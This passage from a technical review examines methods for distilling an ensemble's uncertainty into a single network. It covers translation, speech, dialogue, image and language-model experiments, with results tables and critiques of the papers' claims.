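U = (1/S) Σₛ (1/Lₛ) Σₗ uₛₗ

S is the number of candidates, Lₛ is the length of candidate s, and uₛₗ is the uncertainty of its token l, computed with the formulas for a single Dirichlet. Dividing by length prevents long sentences from looking uncertain just because they have more tokens. With enough samples, this average gives the correct RMI for whole sentences, but not the correct mutual information.

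Ryabinin and colleagues distilled ten large Transformers, the standard network for translation, trained on the WMT'17 English–German data with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens. They measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap of words and phrases with a human translation. The other columns give the ROC-AUC for total uncertainty and then for RMI. The OOD inputs are sentences in German and French, English sentences with shuffled tokens, and transcripts of spoken English.

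| Model | BLEU | German | French | Shuffled | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.8 | 32.8 / – | 27.1 / – | 80.7 / – | 73.7 / – |
| SEnD (ordinary distillation) | 29.4 | 35.4 / – | 15.6 / – | 79.5 / – | 75.9 / – |
| PD-SEnD² | 29.5 | 38.3 / 70.9 | 15.9 / 60.1 | 78.3 / 97.1 | 77.0 / 78.5 |
| Ensemble | 30.1 | 39.5 / 82.4 | 25.0 / 73.6 | 83.7 / 97.4 | 67.8 / 73.7 |

On translation, the student gets a little over half of the ensemble's gain in BLEU, about as much as with ordinary distillation. This is good evidence that training with the new loss works properly with 40,000 classes, forty times as many as in ImageNet.

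Knowledge uncertainty adds a great deal here, unlike on ImageNet. The student's total uncertainty scores only 15.9% on French, probably because the student confidently copies foreign input, as Malinin and Gales had found with a similar ensemble. Flagging *low* uncertainty instead wouldn't fix this, because the same detector would then miss the shuffled sentences. RMI is above chance on all four sets.

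Ryabinin and colleagues write that "in all cases" PD-SEnD² gives uncertainty measures that outperform those of single networks and ordinary distillation, and that are highly competitive with the ensemble's. The first claim holds with RMI, but with total uncertainty the distilled model does worse than a single network on shuffled and French input. The second claim holds for shuffled sentences and speech transcripts, where the distilled model beats the ensemble, but it trails by 11.5 points on German and 13.5 on French.

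The choice of measure also matters more here than on ImageNet. On French, the student's mutual information scores 63.8%, slightly better than its RMI, but its expected pairwise KL scores only 51.9%. Expected pairwise KL depends only on the precision, so the student's precision alone barely separates French from English.

Knowledge uncertainty did not help with finding bad translations. In their preprint, Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 100% if uncertainty ranks translations perfectly from worst to best and 0% if it does no better than random. A single network scored 36.0%, ordinary distillation 35.6%, and PD-SEnD² 35.9% with total uncertainty and 35.8% with RMI. They described PD-SEnD² as an improvement over ordinary distillation, but the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The NeurIPS version omits this test.

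### Speech recognition

The speech experiment went worst. Its ensemble had six networks that turn recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, into text with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. The usual measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. The second measure is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token. A confident mistake raises it sharply, and lower is better for both measures. Each cell gives word error rate and then NLL:

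| Model | Clean audiobooks | Harder audiobooks | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 6.1 / 0.35 | 15.2 / 0.86 | 56.8 / 5.71 |
| SEnD | 6.2 / 0.36 | 15.5 / 0.90 | 56.0 / 6.06 |
| PD-SEnD² | 7.1 / 0.25 | 17.0 / 0.68 | 54.8 / 3.85 |
| Ensemble | 4.2 / 0.20 | 11.3 / 0.48 | 50.4 / 4.05 |

On audiobooks, the PD-SEnD² student makes more errors than an ordinary network, which defeats much of the purpose of distilling an ensemble. Ordinary distillation doesn't improve on a single network either, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. But the PD-SEnD² student's probabilities are much better than those of the ordinary network or the ordinary distilled student. On recordings of meetings, a kind of speech it never trained on, it makes fewer errors than both and has a lower NLL than the ensemble. Ryabinin and colleagues take more errors alongside a better NLL as a sign of underfitting,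 meaning that the student hasn't learned its training data well enough. They suggest, but did not try, training longer with less regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely).

The student's total uncertainty works well for OOD detection. It scores 76.6% on the harder audiobooks, 94.4% on meetings and 99.9% on French speech, matching or beating a single network on each set. The student's RMI is weaker on meetings, at 75.2% against the ensemble's 94.8%. Its mutual information scores 50.0% on all three sets, while the ensemble's scores 76.6%, 94.9% and 99.9%.

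Ryabinin and colleagues also attribute the poor knowledge uncertainty to underfitting. That may explain the weak RMI, but it explains less convincingly a score of exactly 50.0% on three such different sets, especially when RMI from the same Dirichlets detects French with 98.8%. A numerical fault seems at least as likely. A measure that gave every recording the same value would score exactly 50%, and when predictions are extremely confident, total and data uncertainty can be so close that rounding removes the difference between them, which is the mutual information.

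### Keeping the training stable

Adding 1 to the concentrations did not remove every numerical problem. Early in training, the student occasionally gives one class of one example an enormous concentration, which can push the precision, the sum of all K concentrations, beyond the largest number that the computer can store. Ryabinin and colleagues prevent this by capping each concentration at that largest number divided by K. They also convert the concentrations to 64-bit numbers before computing the loss, because copying the ensemble accurately often requires a wider range of values than the usual lower-precision formats allow.

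The other practical problem is the size of the targets. The original recipe stores the ensemble's predictions, which would take 1.6 megabytes per token of text with ten members, a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens and four bytes per number. Ryabinin and colleagues instead kept the whole ensemble in memory and ran it on each batch during training. For translation, this left room for only 1,024 tokens per step, so they accumulated gradients over 32 steps before each weight update. Distillation therefore requires hardware that can hold all ten networks, and the savings begin only once the student is in use.

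## Later comparisons and objections

Ryabinin and colleagues tested the student's uncertainty mainly on out-of-distribution detection. A few months after their preprint, van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy*, tested whether such uncertainty helps a dialogue system make better decisions. Malinin worked on both papers, so the second was not an independent test.

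The system helps people find hotels and restaurants. Its belief tracker uses the conversation to estimate probabilities for what the user wants, such as a price range, and its policy chooses the reply. A policy that receives the tracker's uncertainty as an input can learn to ask again instead of acting on a guess.

Van Niekerk and colleagues trained ten trackers on different random subsets of the data and distilled them with the PD-EnD² loss. The ensemble took 768 milliseconds per turn, while a single tracker took 78. The distilled tracker got every detail right in 51.2% of turns, about the same as a single tracker's 51.1%, but its calibration error was 7.1% instead of 15.1%. Ordinary distillation did about as well, with 52.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 7.5%.

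They then had 380 people hold about 550 conversations with each of six versions of the system. The table gives the percentage of conversations that the users rated as successful:

| Tracker | Policy without uncertainty | Policy with uncertainty | Uncertainty supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 48.99 | 67.05 | Confidence |
| Ordinary distillation | 64.09 | 68.25 | Confidence and total uncertainty |
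| PD-EnD² | 66.25 | 71.61 | Confidence and knowledge uncertainty |

Uncertainty helped every tracker, but the evidence that *knowledge* uncertainty is especially useful is weaker. With uncertainty, PD-EnD² scored 3.4 points higher than ordinary distillation, but it scored 2.2 points higher even when neither policy received any uncertainty. Van Niekerk and colleagues report the 3.4-point lead as significant, yet with 550 conversations per system the standard error of such a difference is about 2.8 points. With simulated users, ordinary distillation with total uncertainty scored higher, at 86.8% compared with 85.2% for PD-EnD² with knowledge uncertainty. The researchers suspect that simulated users are less ambiguous than real ones.

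### Modelling logits instead of probabilities

Fathullah and colleagues, who include Gales, kept the idea of distilling a distribution but dropped the Dirichlet. Their student predicts a centre μₖ and a scale σₖ for the logit of each class, which together define a Laplace distribution:

p(z) = Πₖ (1 / 2σₖ) exp( −|zₖ − μₖ| / σₖ )

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two ensemble members can predict the same probabilities from very different logits. Fathullah and colleagues remove this difference by subtracting the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which makes each logit the log-probability of its class. They train the student on the negative log-likelihood of the members' logits plus the ordinary distillation loss, which makes training more reliable. To measure uncertainty, they draw several sets of logits from the student and treat them as the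 predictions of an ensemble.

They tested this on English–German translation. To save computation, most students learned from a snapshot ensemble, which consists of copies of one network saved at different points in a single training run. This ensemble took 1.5 times as long to train as one network, against five times for five separate networks. The last three columns give the ROC-AUC for knowledge uncertainty, measured by mutual information, with news as the ordinary text:

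| Model | BLEU | Medical text | Reddit posts | Wikipedia articles on Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 26.7 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| Snapshot ensemble (teacher) | 26.5 | 62.6 | 63.1 | 47.4 |
| Dirichlet student (proxy target) | 27.0 | 57.1 | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Laplace student | 27.1 | 73.1 | 66.8 | 48.8 |

The Dirichlet student translates as well as the Laplace student, which supports the claim that the proxy target solves the convergence problem. Its knowledge uncertainty is worse than the Laplace student's on all three sets and worse than its teacher's on two. On a larger English–Russian task, the Dirichlet student came within about two points of its teacher on every set, but the Laplace student was still about ten points ahead of it on medical and Wikipedia text.

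Fathullah and colleagues investigated why a student can detect unfamiliar text better than the ensemble it copies. They fitted a Laplace distribution directly to the deep ensemble's logits for each token and measured uncertainty from new samples. Without a student, this raised the score on medical text from 61.9% to 72.1%, close to the Laplace student's 73.1%. Most of the gain on medical text therefore seems to come from the Laplace distribution itself. It has long tails and varies each logit independently, so its samples can disagree in ways that the five original networks do not.

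This explanation is incomplete, because on Reddit posts the same procedure lowered the ensemble's score from 63.7% to 56.1%, while the Laplace student reached 66.8%. Sentence length may also matter. The ensemble becomes more confident in longer translations, so it gives low uncertainty to unfamiliar texts with long sentences, whereas the Laplace student's total uncertainty hardly depends on length. Fathullah and colleagues leave the full cause open, but their result means that copying an ensemble's disagreement more faithfully is not always the best way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

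### Students much smaller than their teachers

*Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, from October 2025, contains the least favourable comparison. Its proposed student model outputs average logits and a few learned patterns of variation. Adding a random mixture of those patterns to the average gives roughly what a new ensemble member would predict.

One rival method is Hydra, the multi-head design that Ryabinin and colleagues had argued against. A Hydra student has a shared body, which runs once per input, and a separate final layer, or head, to imitate each teacher. Disagreement among the heads measures knowledge uncertainty.

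Jonggeon Park, Giung Nam and colleagues presented another competing method, based on flow matching, in 2025. It moves random noise in small steps until the noise resembles a teacher's logits. Unlike a Dirichlet, it can in principle represent a distribution of any shape, including one with two opposing groups.

All the students learned from four teachers:

| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 calibration error (%) | TinyImageNet accuracy (%) |
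|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 81.4 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 68.7 |
| Four separate small networks | 79.3 | 1.04 | 12.90 | 57.1 |
| Hydra | 77.4 | 1.29 | 12.70 | 56.8 |
| PD-EnD² | 67.6 | 1.24 | 7.35 | 51.6 |
| Flow matching | 64.2 | 1.67 | 11.35 | – |
| Latent factor model | 79.7 | 0.90 | 9.45 | 58.3 |

On CIFAR-100, PD-EnD² is almost 14 points less accurate than the teachers, but it has the lowest calibration error of any student. Its negative log-likelihood is slightly better than Hydra's, although Hydra is far more accurate.

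The student network in this experiment has about 0.4 million parameters, while each teacher has about 5.9 million. Ryabinin and colleagues used a student that takes as much compute to run as one ensemble member, so this is a much harder test. Size alone can't explain the result, though, because Hydra reaches 77.4% with the same small network.

Some of the gap may come from how the paper implemented PD-EnD². Its printed formula adds 1 only to the target's concentrations. If the code does the same, the student learns a flattened average, though the effect is milder with 100 classes than with 1,000. Flattening doesn't change which class is most likely, but it weakens the training signal and makes the student less confident, which could help its calibration. The paper also describes one set of training settings for all the methods, with no separate tuning for PD-EnD².

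The rival methods' accuracy on CIFAR-100 is surprisingly high. The best student there loses less than two points with about a fifteenth of one teacher's parameters. On TinyImageNet, where the student is as wide as a teacher and has 16 layers instead of 28, the best student loses more than ten. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about using PD-EnD² with very small students, but it doesn't reliably measure how much accuracy the method loses.

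PD-EnD² did better at OOD detection. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, its mutual information scored 84.3% on CIFAR-100 images and 84.6% on TinyImageNet images. These were the highest scores of any student, though the lead over the latent factor model was within the variation between runs. Hydra scored only 66.4% and 67.1%, which supports Ryabinin and colleagues' objection that heads that share nearly the whole network don't preserve an ensemble's disagreement well. On photographs of house numbers, the latent factor model clearly beat PD-EnD², with 93.6% against 84.3%.

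### Whether a Dirichlet can describe an ensemble

Malinin and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a Dirichlet may be too limited for real ensembles. For example, two members that predict (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) agree exactly on the first class and disagree about the other two. Their average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and their RMI is 0.112, so the proxy target has a precision of about 9.0. Under that Dirichlet, the first probability has a standard deviation of 0.16 and the other two have 0.14, so the target varies most for the class on which the members agree.

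A Dirichlet can't avoid this, because once the average is fixed, a single number controls the spread of every class. The Laplace student has a separate scale for each class. Fathullah and colleagues suggest this is one reason for its better scores.

In their preprint, Ryabinin and colleagues reply that the student needs to capture only the ensemble's average and its "bulk-diversity properties", so that the student's uncertainty ranks inputs in a similar order to the ensemble's. This is a good answer for out-of-distribution detection, but not for someone who wants to know which classes the ensemble disagrees about.

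The proxy target doesn't always preserve the ranking either, as its mutual information on ImageNet-O showed. But the flow-matching student, which has no such restriction on shape, was less accurate than PD-EnD² in the 2025 comparison.

### The critique of evidential deep learning

Another objection comes from the debate about evidential deep learning, a family of methods that train a network on labelled data to output a distribution over predictions, usually without an ensemble. Prior Networks are an early example. In 2024, Shen and colleagues and, separately, Jürgens and colleagues questioned whether such networks represent knowledge uncertainty.

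The doubt is reasonable because a training set usually has one label per input and contains no examples of a spread of predictions, so something other than the data has to determine the precision. If a developer trains a Prior Network by reverse KL and gives every training example a target with a precision of 103, the network's precision at the optimum is also 103, because its concentrations are the average of the targets'. This is true whether it had a thousand training examples or a million. Knowledge uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates, but this precision stays at the value the developer chose.

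That argument does not apply to a student of a real ensemble, because the student's target precision comes from measured disagreement among the ensemble's members. If more training data halves the ensemble's RMI, the target precision doubles. The student therefore has a definite quantity to learn, and researchers can check its answer against the ensemble.

The target sets the student's precision only on the inputs used for distillation, so the student has to generalise to other inputs, which it did badly on ImageNet-O. The student also reproduces any flaws in the ensemble's disagreement as a measure of knowledge uncertainty. For example, disagreement among networks that differ only in their random starting values does not measure how much the predictions would change with different training data. Van Niekerk and colleagues' ensemble covered some of that variation because they trained each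 member on a different subset of the data.

### Small models that estimate a large model's uncertainty

Training several copies of a large language model is so expensive that there may be no ensemble to distil. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several small models instead. Developers already run small "draft" models to speed up large ones: the draft proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Park and colleagues estimate the large model's knowledge uncertainty at each token as

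(1/J) Σⱼ KL(qⱼ ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

Here J is the number of drafts, qⱼ is the prediction of draft j, q̄ is the drafts' average prediction, and p is the large model's average prediction, which a separately distilled model supplies. The first term is the drafts' mutual information, and the second measures how far the drafts as a group are from the large model.

The test used school mathematics problems, a large model with 8 billion parameters and six draft models with 3 billion each. Each draft learned from a different part of the large model's answers. The typical error in the uncertainty estimate was 0.327 with untrained drafts and 0.204 with trained ones, a drop of about 37%. But the better estimates did not improve the detection of wrong answers, where ROC-AUC was 78.4% with trained drafts and 78.5% with untrained ones. Training did reduce calibration error, from 7.6% to 5.8%.

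Park and colleagues also warn against reverse KL, because it favours a teacher's most likely outputs and can hide real uncertainty. Two rival distillation methods that they describe as using reverse KL had errors of about 0.30 and 0.31. Those methods match one prediction to another, so a student that drops the less likely answers loses information about uncertainty. The warning doesn't apply directly to PD-EnD², which matches one Dirichlet distribution to another, because the target's precision explicitly specifies how much disagreement the student should reproduce.

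A more serious limitation is how the experiment estimates "true" uncertainty. Park and colleagues made three copies of the large model by adding random noise to its parameters, then measured how much the copies disagreed. The copies share all their training, so they probably also share most of their mistakes.

### Errors that all the members share

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, examine such shared mistakes directly. They start from a model's average loss on the next token. Some of that loss, E, is unavoidable because text is unpredictable. For well-calibrated models, they treat the rest as knowledge uncertainty and divide it in two:

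L̄ − E = [ L̄ − L(ensemble) ] + [ L(ensemble) − E ]

L̄ is the members' average loss. The first bracket is the improvement from combining the members. It is called visible uncertainty because it exists only when the members disagree. The second bracket, called invisible uncertainty, is the error that remains in the combined prediction.

Visible uncertainty is closely related to RMI. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly combine members' predictions by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling. The first bracket is then the average KL-divergence from the combined prediction to each member's prediction. For ensemble B from the earlier examples, this average is 0.21 and the RMI is 0.23.

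An ensemble's members can agree closely and still be wrong. Ensemble A's members nearly agree on (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but if the true probabilities were (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), their average prediction would have an excess loss of 0.63 nats, about thirty times the ensemble's mutual information.

Across several families of language models, both parts shrink as the models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. In the Pythia family, the fitted curves imply that a model ten times larger has 37% less visible uncertainty and 48% less invisible uncertainty. Disagreement, the visible part, therefore makes up a growing share of the combined uncertainty. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of E.

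Ensembles that save compute by sharing training show much less disagreement between their members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. Models that separated halfway through disagreed about 63% less than fully independent ones. Pairs that share most of their training and then differ only in small added sets of weights, called LoRA adapters, disagree a quarter to half as much as pairs that continue training all their weights from the same point. Less disagreement does not always mean worse detection, since Fathullah and colleagues' snapshot ensemble did about as well as their deep ensemble. But it gives a student a smaller estimate of its teachers' epistemic uncertainty.

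A distilled student therefore can't learn about errors its teachers share from their disagreement. The proxy target for ensemble A has a precision of about 42 whether the ensemble's average prediction is right or badly wrong, and a perfect student would reproduce that precision in both cases. Better losses and more flexible distributions don't change this, because they only affect how well the student copies the disagreement.

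A small student also lacks some of its teachers' knowledge. On CIFAR-100, the PD-EnD² student was 67.6% accurate and learned its knowledge uncertainty from teachers that were 81.4% accurate. When all four teachers recognise an image and the student does not, training still pushes the student towards low knowledge uncertainty.
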